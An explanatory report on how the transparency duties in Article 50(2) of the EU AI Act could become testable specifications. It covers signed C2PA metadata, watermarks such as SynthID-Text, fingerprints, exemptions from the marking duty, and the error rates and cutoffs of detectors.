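# Turning AI transparency duties into testable technical specifications

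## The legal duty and what makes a specification testable

Generative AI systems produce images, voices, videos and texts that people often cannot tell from human work. Lawmakers have responded with transparency duties. Some require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and others require them to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The European Union, China, California and India now have rules on marking. The EU's rules are part of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a 2024 law that applies directly in every member state.

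Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give their purpose as reducing impersonation, deception, misinformation, large-scale manipulation and fraud. The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. One company can be both. For example, a company that builds an image generator in-house and makes deep fakes with it must, as provider, mark them in machine-readable form and, as deployer, label them visibly.

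### What Article 50(2) asks for

Under Article 50(2), as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must ensure that the outputs "are marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Any judgement of feasibility must take into account the peculiarities and limits of each type of content, the costs of implementation, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which technical standards may reflect. The paragraph also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the deployer's input, and systems that the law authorises for work against crime.

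Providers can use several techniques. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as which program made it, and a cryptographic signature on the metadata reveals later tampering. A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the content itself, such as in a picture's pixels, that a matching detector can find. A fingerprint is a short code that a provider computes from a finished output and stores for checking suspect copies later. A detector checks content for a mark and reports the result.

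An engineer at an image-generator company could test part of Article 50(2) immediately, by checking whether the system's output files carry a machine-readable mark. The four adjectives are harder to test. To test whether the mark is "robust", she would need to know what it must survive (compression, cropping, a screenshot, a determined attacker) and how often. To test whether it is "reliable", she would need to know how many mistakes a detector may make, and whether missing a synthetic picture is worse than flagging a real photograph as synthetic. Testing "interoperable" requires a list of the other systems hers must work with, and testing "effective" requires an aim and some evidence that people reach it.

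Three qualifiers then loosen whatever answers she finds. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, and it takes into account cost and the state of the art, which is roughly the technique the field accepts as good practice at the time. The company still has good reason to want a definite answer, because authorities can fine a provider up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms.

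### Why the words stay open

Legislators have decent reasons for writing this way. Marking techniques change quickly, so the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, intends to review the EU's voluntary code on the subject at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Changing a figure in the Act itself would require a vote of the European Parliament and the Council of member states. Even a four-month grace period for systems already on sale required an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 50(2) also covers four media, and no single figure would suit both a two-minute video and a two-line message. Legislators presumably also find it easier to agree on adjectives than on numbers.

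Since the 1980s, much EU product law has set only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of these bodies writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows it usually gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take the product to meet the law unless someone shows otherwise.

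This division of labour works badly when the standards come late, as they did for high-risk AI systems, which face much stricter rules under the AI Act. In the amending regulation, European Union legislators conceded that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They granted no such delay to new generative systems under Article 50(2), so providers of those systems had to comply while much of the detail was only weeks old.

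### Five parts of a testable specification

A requirement is testable when it states five things:

1. The property: what the product must have or do.
2. The metric: the quantity that stands in for the property.
3. The test conditions: the inputs, settings and tools with which someone measures it.
4. The threshold: the value that separates a pass from a fail.
5. The judge: the person or body whose measurement or verdict counts.

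Web accessibility illustrates all five, and it is closely related to Article 50 because the European Commission names the EU's accessibility directives among the rules that Article 50 information may have to meet. The 2016 directive on public-sector websites requires sites to be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust". Those words are no more precise than the ones in Article 50(2). Both texts use "robust", but in the directive it means that a page works with different browsers and screen readers. For the text on a page, the technical requirement for "perceivable" comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines of the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the web's technical standards. The European standard EN 301 549 adopts it.

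The property is that readers can make out the text against its background. The metric is a contrast ratio:

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

Here L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The ratio runs from 1, for text in the same colour as its background, to 21, for black on white. The tester calculates luminance from the colour codes in the page, so the screen and the lighting in the room don't affect the result. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, and large text at least 3 to 1. Mid-grey text (#767676) on a white page reaches 4.54 and passes. The next lighter grey, #777777, reaches 4.48 and fails, although hardly anyone could see the difference. National bodies check public websites for compliance and report to the Commission.

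The 4.5 to 1 threshold reflects a choice about which readers the rule should serve. Older display standards recommended 3 to 1 for readers with normal sight. The Consortium multiplied that by 1.5 to make up for the contrast sensitivity that people lose at a visual acuity of 20/40, which is typical at around 80 years of age. People with weaker sight need more contrast, and a stricter optional level of 7 to 1 exists for them. The ratio also covers only part of the legal term "perceivable". A page can pass on contrast and still be hard to read because the letters are tiny, and the term also covers things like video captions, which have their own criteria. The standard therefore gives engineers a test they can run in a second, but the cut-off is partly arbitrary and the property it tests is narrower than the one in the law.

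The same can be done for a watermark, at least on paper. A rule for image generators could require that the detector still find the watermark in at least 95 per cent of 10,000 watermarked pictures after each is saved once as a JPEG file at quality 75, with an independent laboratory running the test. The numbers are only illustrative, but the rule has all five parts. If it left out the compression setting, a provider could choose one so mild that any watermark would pass, and if it left out the laboratory, the provider could run the test itself. Even the complete rule has a flaw, because a detector that reported every picture as watermarked would score 100 per cent. The rule therefore needs a second metric with its own threshold, the false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked content that a detector wrongly reports as marked.

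Who judges compliance matters more here than in the accessibility case. Anyone can recompute a contrast ratio from a public web page and get the same answer. A watermark can be found only with a matching detector. Where no public industry standard exists, the European Commission for now lets providers use their own detectors, provided that these work together with other providers' detectors. An outsider may then be unable to repeat the measurement without the provider's help.

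Article 50(2) supplies the first of the five parts by naming the properties, and other provisions of the Act supply the last by naming the judges. These are the market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products against EU law, together with the AI Office for certain systems. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act leaves out the metric, the test conditions and the threshold. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), two economists and a legal scholar in Argentina, write that the statute sets no single threshold and that standards, codes and supervisory practice will together settle what counts as compliance. They see some use in this. Because the four properties depend on context, a provider can issue a technical certificate that holds only for stated types of content, text lengths, languages and kinds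 of editing, and an auditor can check a claim that narrow.

A test result is evidence about a provider's conduct, but it would not decide the legal question alone, because the three qualifiers govern how much weight it carries. If a watermark failed the hypothetical JPEG test, its provider could still argue that nothing better was feasible, or that the better method cost too much for its small gain. If the watermark passed, an authority could reply that good practice had advanced since the test was written. Delbianco and colleagues add that the duty concerns the marking and detection system as a whole. Article 50(2) does not require a firm verdict on every output, so one missed picture does not amount to a breach.

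### The instruments and their dates

The EU has issued several texts that supply some of the missing parts, but their legal force varies considerably.

| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Binding law; Article 50 applies only from August 2026 |
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code) | Voluntary; adds no duties to those in the Act |
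| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force from 27 July | Binding law; amends the Act |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes its Guidelines on Article 50 | Non-binding interpretation |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 begins to apply | Providers of new systems must comply from the first day |
| 2 December 2026 | The transition for older systems ends | Article 50(2) now covers old and new systems alike |

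The Code has the most engineering detail of these texts, and it is the only voluntary one. Independent experts drafted it, and companies that sign it (signatories) undertake to carry out its measures. The European Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have assessed it as adequate, which gives signatories an easier way to demonstrate compliance but not certainty. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm overview, points out that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and EU legislators wrote in the recitals of the amending regulation that codes of this kind grant no presumption of conformity. A public body whose website meets EN 301 549 is in a stronger legal position than a provider that fully follows the Code.

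In its Guidelines, the European Commission explains how it interprets Article 50, including which outputs the duty does not cover. It defines each of the four qualities in a sentence but gives no figure for any of them. An authority will probably follow this interpretation, but the Court of Justice can reject it.

For providers of new systems, the duty began less than eight weeks after the final Code and 13 days after the Guidelines. The grace period for older systems was not yet in force when the Commission published the Guidelines, because the amending regulation did not appear in the Official Journal until 24 July.

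That grace period covered only the marking duty, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The provider of a 2025 chatbot that also generates images therefore had to ensure from 2 August that users were told they were talking to a machine, but had until 2 December to start marking the images.

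## What counts as marking content in a machine-readable format

In its Guidelines, the European Commission treats a mark as machine-readable if software can easily identify, recognise and extract it without human help. An engineer can test most of this by running a program over a batch of output files and counting how often it returns the mark. Only "easily" has no obvious metric, since the Commission sets no limit on time, cost or computing power.

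A visible label, such as the words "made with AI" in the corner of a picture, does not meet the definition by itself. It is meant for people to read, and the Commission accepts it only as an addition to a machine-readable mark. Visible labels mainly help deployers meet their separate duty to label deep fakes. A program could read the words with text recognition, but it could not tell a provider's label from a photograph of a poster with the same words.

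Software can also sometimes recognise a synthetic picture that carries no mark, using statistical traces left by the generator. The Code's drafters call this forensic detection. Even a perfect forensic detector would not satisfy Article 50(2), which requires outputs to be marked as well as detectable. In the European Commission's final text of the Code, forensic detection is an optional way to find content whose marks someone has removed, because the drafters judged it too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements.

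### Why a mark needs a detector

The Commission reads Article 50(2) as two linked duties, to mark the output and to make it detectable, and a provider must fulfil both to comply. On this reading, a provider that watermarks every image its system makes but keeps the detector in-house is in breach. Without the detector, a newspaper's picture desk cannot tell a watermarked image from an ordinary one, so the mark does not help the people the law is meant to protect. Providers must therefore make the means of detection available to anyone who may come across the content, and the results must be in a form people can read.

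Under the Code, signatories must supply a detector for every marking technique they use. They can publish a specification that others can use to build one, release software, or run an online service. Detection is free, although a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if its running costs are substantial. A signatory who retires a detector must replace it with one that still finds the old marks. If a company closes down without a replacement, it must hand its detector to the market surveillance authorities, since its marked pictures will go on circulating. An outsider can check in minutes whether a detector exists and is open to the public, which is possible for few other points in this area.

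### How signed metadata works

The best-developed format for signed metadata is Content Credentials. Its publisher is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a flooded street. Its software, and later the software of anyone who checks the picture, goes through these steps:

1. Record: the generator's software writes short statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. One of them states that an AI system created it. The format has a dedicated field for this, so a program does not have to interpret a sentence.
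2. Hash: the software runs the file's bytes through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same string, and a change to a single bit gives a completely different one. The software stores the picture's hash as another assertion, leaving out the stretch of the file where the record itself will sit. It then hashes each assertion and lists those hashes in one document, the claim.
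3. Signature: the software signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one assertion contains the hash of the picture, so a single signature protects everything.
4. Certificate: a public key is only a number and does not reveal its owner. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for key holders, issues a certificate that ties the key to a named signer. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, and C2PA (2025) opens that list to any authority that meets its certificate policy. A time-stamp authority can also confirm that the signed record existed at a certain moment, so the signature remains checkable after the certificate expires.
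5. Embedding: the software packs assertions, claim and signature into a bundle called a manifest and writes it into the image file.
6. Verification: a checking program, or validator, tests the signature, the time-stamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. It then compares the assertions with their hashes, and finally recomputes the hash of the picture itself. This is the order in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an earlier edition of the specification.

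Suppose a forger wants the flood picture to pass as a camera photograph. If she changes the assertion about AI, its hash no longer matches the claim. If she updates the claim to match, the signature fails. If she signs the new claim with her own key, she needs a certificate from an authority on the list. Her easiest option is to delete the manifest, which C2PA acknowledges anyone can do. The picture then looks like a file that never had one.

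A valid C2PA signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not whether the record is true. The C2PA specification attributes to the signer only the assertions that the claim lists as "created". Those listed as "gathered", such as details a user typed in, are not the signer's own statements. A test of whether the provider itself declared the picture AI-made therefore has to check which list the declaration is in.

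The hash makes signed metadata precise but fragile because, according to C2PA, it matches only this one file and not even a resized or re-encoded copy. When someone re-saves the flood picture in ordinary software, the program compresses the pixels again and writes different bytes. It may drop the manifest, or it may copy it across, in which case the validator reports that the hash and the picture no longer match. A screenshot removes the manifest because the phone builds a new file from only what is on the screen. Platforms that drop metadata on upload also remove it. An editing program that supports the format avoids the problem by signing a new manifest and keeping the old one inside it as a record of the source picture.

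### Two layers, with two exceptions

A watermark has roughly the opposite strengths. It can survive re-saving or a screenshot, but its detector gives a statistical answer where a signature check gives a definite one. For images, audio, video and text inside a file format, signatories of the European Commission's Code must therefore apply both layers:

- signed and time-stamped metadata stating whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated
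- an imperceptible watermark

In the first layer, signatories must keep their signing keys secret unless the setting makes that impossible, for instance when a model runs on the user's own computer and the key has to be there too. They can omit the time-stamp on systems that have no information about the time.

The two-layer rule comes from the Code, and neither the Act nor the Guidelines contains it. The Commission allows a provider to rely on one technique if that technique meets all four quality requirements. The Code concludes that no single technique currently does, at least for content that can spread online. The rule stops applying to any signatory that can prove to the authorities that one technique does as well as the two together. The rule is much easier to test than the four quality requirements, because an inspector with the right detectors can count the layers.

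Counting the layers of marking does not show whether they work together. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), found that combining a signed manifest with a watermark is strongest when the watermark carries an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. If a screenshot destroys the embedded manifest, a validator can then read the watermark and fetch the copy. The study modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks, and only 20 gave what it calls high-confidence authentication. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, that level requires either an intact manifest or a watermark that points to one. The Code's marking measures do not require signatories to link their layers in this way. A signatory can meet the two-layer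 rule with a watermark that only signals "made by our system", but a screenshot of its output would lose the manifest and fall short of high-confidence authentication.

Under the Code, one layer of marking is enough in two cases. One is AI inside physical products whose output is mainly instructive and stays in a closed environment, such as a car's navigation system. Metadata alone is enough for these products, and the Code's robustness requirement does not apply, but they must have effective technical measures that stop anyone from capturing the output and spreading it. Under a strict reading, hardly any product qualifies, since a passenger can record the car's voice on a phone. Authorities will presumably require only measures inside the product, such as the absence of an export function.

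The other exception is for free-form text, which the Code defines as a raw sequence of characters with no file structure around it. The drafters consider such text unable to carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Containerised text, which sits inside a format such as PDF or Word, needs both a watermark and metadata. The distinction is unclear for websites, because the drafters give HTML files as an example of containerised text and "the text that is shown on a website" as an example of free-form text, even though websites use HTML to show text. Providers can only apply the distinction by looking at how their system delivers the output. The same answer counts as free-form in a chat window and as containerised in a downloadable Word file.

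Free-form text can carry metadata, though by an unusual method. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. C2PA matches each one to one of the 256 possible values of a byte, so a whole manifest can be written invisibly into the text and survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, a paper for the Unicode Technical Committee, object that this breaks the Unicode rules for these characters. They add that the committee had already agreed that invisible control characters are generally a poor way to carry such information because they can disrupt search and text display, although they accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to do so. The documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the method, restricts it to cases where nothing else is feasible,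 and the library includes a function that removes the characters. The Code's premise that free-form text has no dependable place for metadata is probably right, but it is a judgement about good practice and could change.

### Fingerprints and logs

Fingerprinting and logging both leave the output unchanged. In logging, the provider keeps a word-for-word copy of each text to compare with suspect content later. The Commission notes that a recital of the AI Act lists both as possible techniques, but the Code lets signatories use them only as a supplement, because the drafters found that neither meets the quality requirements alone.

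A cryptographic hash changes completely when one bit changes, but a fingerprint is designed to change very little, so that a re-saved picture still matches. As a result, two different pictures that look alike can also match. C2PA describes fingerprints as "not statistically unique" and forbids using them in place of the hash that ties a manifest to its file. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting cannot provide high-confidence validation and becomes expensive at scale, though they recommend it for manual forensic work in high-risk cases.

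Logging works best for text, but the provider has to keep a copy of what its users generated. Signatories who log must let users control what is stored and for how long, and a user who has a text deleted also removes the evidence that a machine wrote it. Both methods depend entirely on the provider's database. Someone who has only the file can extract nothing from it, which fits poorly with the Commission's definition of machine-readable.

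### Where the duty stops

The Commission leaves some outputs outside Article 50(2), mainly because the rule is meant to protect people from deception. The duty therefore does not cover content that no person is meant to perceive, interpret or act on. It also does not cover outputs in which the AI creates nothing new, such as a music playlist or a robot's sensor readings. Live scenes in a video game may go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible, nobody stores the scenes, and players know that AI generates them. The table applies the rules to seven harder cases.

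| Output | Rule that decides | Mark needed? | Can software check the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code with comments | Guidelines: languages that a computer is meant to process | No | Mostly, but not for comments |
| Image caption | Guidelines: short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols | No | No, as there is no length limit |
| Message from one AI agent to another | Guidelines: machine-to-machine output that no person sees | No | Only from the system's design and logs |
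| An agent's reasoning steps | Guidelines: intermediate processing | No | Yes, inside the provider's system |
| Internal industrial output | Guidelines: three conditions, all of which must hold | No, if all three hold | Partly |
| Human photo edited by AI | Article 50(2): standard editing and insubstantial changes | Only if the edit is substantial | No |
| Text of 150 tokens | The Code: no watermark below 200 tokens | In a file, metadata; in a chat, none | Yes, with an agreed way of counting |

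The exclusion of code may extend to natural-language comments that form an integral part of it. A parser can confirm that a file is valid Python, but it can't tell whether the comments meet that condition, and a user could have a system write a 2,000-word article inside a comment block without breaking the program. HTML is a markup language, and the Commission excludes markup, yet text in an HTML file needs both layers under the Code. The sensible reading is probably that the tags need no mark but the article that visitors read does, and a parser can separate the two. C2PA has an embedding method for structured text that would suit code, so technical feasibility does not explain the exclusion.

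The Commission groups captions with single words, interface labels and the alternative text that screen readers use, but sets no word limit that software could check. Without one, a provider must decide alone whether a 60-word caption under a news photograph is still a "short sequence", although a caption of that length can easily contain the false claim that makes the picture misleading.

Messages between AI agents may look exactly like ordinary emails. If two purchasing agents settle a delivery date in fluent English, their messages need no marks as long as only machines process them. If the system copies in a manager, a person is reading AI-generated text and the exclusion for machine-only exchanges no longer applies. The message is the same in both cases, so no detector could tell from it whether marks are required. An auditor has to examine where the system sends its messages and who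 can open them.

A provider can usually separate an agent's reasoning from its answer automatically, because the system produces them in distinct stages. The marking duty is less clear when a chatbot shows the user its reasoning or a summary of it. The Commission names reasoning as an intermediate step outside the duty. But it also lists AI-generated summaries of text among the changes that require marking, and the rule's purpose suggests marking whatever a person reads. The Guidelines do not resolve this conflict, so marking the displayed text is safer.

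Industrial output is exempt from marking only if it meets three conditions. It must be strictly technical, like an engineering design or a maintenance instruction. It must be meant only for a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations. The company must not intend it for outsiders and must have safeguards, such as restricted accounts, against foreseeable misuse. Software can verify the accounts and the access list. A person has to judge whether a text is "strictly technical", and a company that uses one assistant for both maintenance instructions and staff newsletters would have to separate the two. In film, games and advertising production, the intermediate versions need no mark but the final output does.

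The Commission's most detailed examples concern photo editing, but this is also where the line between exempt and non-exempt edits is hardest to check. An edit triggers the marking duty if the AI changes the picture's meaning, style or intent. According to the Commission, a photographer can remove dust spots or red-eye, blur faces, or turn a black-and-white picture into colour without triggering the duty. Replacing a face or altering someone's skin colour triggers it, and so does removing a person where this changes what the picture means. The share of altered pixels is not a reliable test, because colourising changes nearly every pixel and is exempt, while erasing one politician from a group portrait may change 3 per cent of them and is not. Logging which tool the user chose doesn't work either, since the same removal tool can delete a litter bin or a witness. The Commission even exempts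 deleting the background, although the background of a protest photograph may be essential to its meaning. A provider can avoid these judgements by marking everything that its editor exports, because the exception removes the duty to mark but doesn't forbid marking. However, a portrait with corrected red-eye would then carry the same mark as a fabricated scene.

The 150-token text is the only one of the seven with a numerical limit. A token is the unit in which language models process text, often a short word or part of one, and 150 of them make roughly 110 English words. Signatories need not watermark text shorter than 200 tokens because it gives a detector too little material, though the drafters expect the limit to fall as methods improve. A 150-token answer in a chat window, where metadata is also unavailable, therefore carries no mark. If the user exports it as a PDF, the file needs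 signed metadata.

A program can count tokens instantly, but models split text differently, and the Code neither defines a token nor names a counting method. The same paragraph could come to 190 tokens in one system and 210 in another. The Code also does not specify whether the count applies to each reply or to the whole conversation. If it applies to each reply, a chatbot that sends twenty replies of 150 tokens can produce 3,000 tokens of unmarked text.

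## Reliable: how often a detector is right

The Code's 200-token limit for text watermarks is based on a judgement about how reliable detectors are. Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be "reliable" for every kind of content, so a provider needs to know how often its detector must be right.

In its Guidelines, the European Commission defines reliability as the capability to "accurately identify and distinguish" a system's AI output from everything else under nominal conditions, meaning that nobody has altered the content. This has to hold for every kind of content the system produces. The definition of robustness is nearly identical but covers edited and attacked content. A reliability test therefore uses the output exactly as it left the system.

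The Code gives more detail. Signatories must achieve "a high level of reliability", as far as that is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. They measure how accurately the detector finds marks in unaltered content, and then how that accuracy changes with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. Set against the five parts of a testable specification, the requirement looks like this:

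| Part | What the Code supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Telling the system's output from other content | Little |
| Metric | Error rate, as one example of a suitable metric | Which errors count |
| Test conditions | Unaltered samples of varied length, size, diversity and meaning, both marked and unmarked, preferably not used in development | Which lengths, languages and subjects, and how many samples |
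| Threshold | "High" reliability and "low" error rates | Any number |
| Judge | The signatory tests, and market surveillance authorities can review | A common benchmark |

The European Commission's glossary in the Code describes error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, that covers only false positives, so a detector that never reported a mark would have an error rate of zero. The drafters can't have meant this, because they also ask how accurately the detector finds marks that are present. A usable specification needs both the false positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of marked content that the detector reports as marked.

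Signatories have to meet the requirement with all their marking techniques combined, which makes reliability fairly easy to achieve for a picture or a PDF. The file is unaltered, so its signed metadata is intact, and a signature check practically never mistakes an unsigned file for a signed one. Free-form text has no signed metadata, so its reliability depends entirely on a watermark and a statistical test.

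### How SynthID-Text marks a sentence

SynthID-Text, developed by Google DeepMind, is the best-documented text watermark in commercial use. Google has used it in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Anthropic uses the same approach in every Claude model it has released since 2 August 2026.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes how the software makes this draw. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the process, which runs as follows:

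1. Seed: the software takes the last four tokens and a secret key and hashes them into a number, the seed. The same four tokens and the same key always give the same seed, and nobody without the key can compute it.
2. Scores: the seed gives each candidate token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. The scores behave like coin flips and have nothing to do with what the token means.
3. Tournament: the software draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities, for instance eight for a three-round tournament, and pairs them at random. In each pair the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance settles a tie. A likely token can enter several times.
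4. Output: the winner becomes the next token of the text. The four-token window moves along by one, and the process starts again.
5. Detection: a detector that holds the key later reads the finished text, recomputes the seed at each position and works out the scores of the tokens that are actually there. It averages them over all positions and rounds. It doesn't need the language model.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather suddenly turned", and the model gives "cold" and "chilly" equal probability. If the key assigns "cold" a 1 and "chilly" a 0 after these four words, then in a one-round tournament "cold" wins whenever the two meet, so it appears three-quarters of the time instead of half. After four different words the preference may be reversed, so readers don't see one word consistently favored. Averaged over all possible seeds, each word keeps exactly the probability the model gave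 it, provided that only two tokens compete in each match.

Text written without the key has an average score of about 0.5, because its author could not favour tokens that score 1. Watermarked text has a higher average. The detector reports a watermark when the average exceeds a cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but increases misses.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

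A tournament can only favour one token over another if they differ. When the model is almost certain of the next token, nearly all the candidates are the same, so the key has little effect on which one is chosen.

For a tournament with a single round and two candidates, this effect has an exact size. Let C be the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same token. If they do, the winner's score is a plain coin flip with an average of 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.75. Together this gives:

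average score of marked text = 0.5 + (1 − C) / 4

If a model gives "cold" and "chilly" a probability of 50 per cent each, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" 95 per cent and one other token the remaining 5 per cent. C is then about 0.905 and the average is only 0.524, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5.

Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models and found that detection was close to chance on computer code, where the next token is often nearly fixed. The European Commission has excluded code from the marking duty, but short factual answers and text in a fixed format have the same weakness and remain covered. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves less room for a watermark, so the problem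 may grow.

### The cutoff and the 200-token line

A provider can calculate a cutoff that keeps false positives below any chosen rate. Delbianco and colleagues derive one for scores between 0 and 1:

cutoff = 0.5 + √( ln(1/a) / (2n) )

Here a is the highest acceptable false positive rate and n is the number of scored tokens. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. This average tends to stray less in longer texts, so the cutoff falls as n rises.

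The table uses a false positive rate of 1 per cent, for which ln(1/a) is about 4.6. It applies the one-round model to text in which every token is a choice between two equally likely options, and to text as predictable as the answer about Paris.

| Tokens | Cutoff | Marked texts caught, even choices (average 0.625) | Marked texts caught, predictable text (average 0.524) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.715 | about 10% | under 1% |
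| 147 | 0.625 | about 50% | about 1% |
| 200 | 0.607 | about 70% | about 1% |
| 400 | 0.576 | about 98% | about 2% |
| 4,080 | 0.524 | practically all | about 50% |

At about 147 tokens, the cutoff falls to 0.625, the average score of marked text. Detection is still unreliable at this length, because about half of marked texts score below that average and go undetected.

The formula is also cautious because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1. For scores that are coin flips, the actual false positive rate at this cutoff is nearer 0.1 per cent than 1 per cent. A provider that calculates the rate directly for coin flips can lower the cutoff for 200 tokens to about 0.582 and keep the rate within 1 per cent. The detector then catches about 89 per cent of texts with even choices, but still only about 5 per cent of predictable ones.

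The Code's drafters chose a 200-token threshold because they judged that current techniques achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length. The simplified model supports this judgment for text in which the language model has a real choice of words. Predictable text needs almost 28 times as many tokens as text with even choices, so 200 are far too few. The threshold depends only on length, although the evidence in a text depends just as much on how freely the language model could choose its words. Anyone can count tokens, but measuring predictability requires the language model's probabilities.

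Delbianco and colleagues read the length threshold as a rule about when to apply a watermark and warn against treating it as a guarantee of detection. In their one-round simulation, the detector made about 0.9 per cent false attributions on unedited 400-token texts and missed about 9 per cent of the marked ones. At 200 tokens, with a tenth of the tokens replaced, it confirmed the mark in only 24 per cent of marked texts. The drafters accept that detection may be less reliable just above the threshold than for very long text, so signatories may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts for now.

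Deployed systems do better than a one-round model because they use more rounds. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30, which gives 30 scores per token and 6,000 for a 200-token text. The formula can't simply be applied to all 6,000, because each round uses up some of the available choice, so later rounds add less evidence than earlier ones. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a plain average of the scores therefore dilutes the strong signal of the early rounds, and that SynthID-Text can give those rounds more weight. The same watermark can thus have different error rates with different detectors, so a reliability figure has to come with the versions of both the watermark and the detector.

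### What the published tests measured

Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on answers that openly available models, including two sizes of Google's Gemma, wrote to questions from a public collection. They fixed the false positive rate at 1 per cent and measured the detection rate at different text lengths. SynthID-Text had a higher detection rate than the best earlier method that also leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, and its lead was largest where the text was most predictable.

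Another detector in the same study could decline to answer. It gives a verdict only when the score is clear enough, and reaches 95 per cent detection at 1 per cent false positives on the texts it does judge. Abstaining is sensible when a verdict could lead to an accusation, but it complicates a compliance test, because a detector could achieve excellent error rates by declining every difficult text. A specification that permits abstention therefore also has to limit how often the detector may abstain.

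In the best-known part of the evaluation, a live experiment on Gemini, Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per cent and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02 per cent, both well within chance. In a separate test on a Gemma model, the watermark slowed text generation by only 0.57 per cent. These are strong results on quality and speed. However, the live experiment did not measure how often a detector recognised watermarked responses or wrongly flagged human text, so it provides no evidence of reliability in the legal sense.

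Nemecek and colleagues found that no company using a text watermark had published how it calibrates its detector. Published error rates come from open models with known settings, and nobody outside the companies can confirm that the detectors for Gemini or Claude have the same rates.

### One error rate can hide several

The Code's drafters were right to ask for results at different lengths. Janga and Zhan (2026) calculated in *How Short Is Too Short?* that a fixed cutoff giving 1 per cent false positives at 200 tokens gives about 5 per cent at 100 tokens and 12 per cent at 50, because the averages of short texts vary more. A watermark provider can avoid this by using the formula above to recalculate the cutoff for each length.

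Janga and Zhan then tested three detectors that look for statistical traces of AI in unmarked text. With cutoffs meant to give 5 per cent false positives at 200 tokens, one detector wrongly flagged 29 per cent of 10-token human passages and another only 1 per cent. As passages got shorter, the second detector's scores for human text moved further from the level that would be flagged, but it also missed nearly all the AI text. False positives also varied with the type of writing. At 50 tokens, one detector using the same cutoff for both sources flagged 13.2 per cent of human passages from Wikipedia but 0.8 per cent of those from news articles.

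Watermark detectors should be less exposed to such differences, since their scores depend on a secret key and not on the writer's style. But the calculation assumes that the scores are independent. If a text repeats a phrase, the same tokens produce the same scores again, and a detector that counts every repetition as new evidence becomes overconfident. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on a different text watermark, reports that at a cutoff that should have flagged 2.28 per cent of human texts, one version of the detector flagged 5.1 per cent of Chinese texts and 4.0 per cent of German ones, because repetitions were frequent in both. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, but a provider still has to test each language to be sure.

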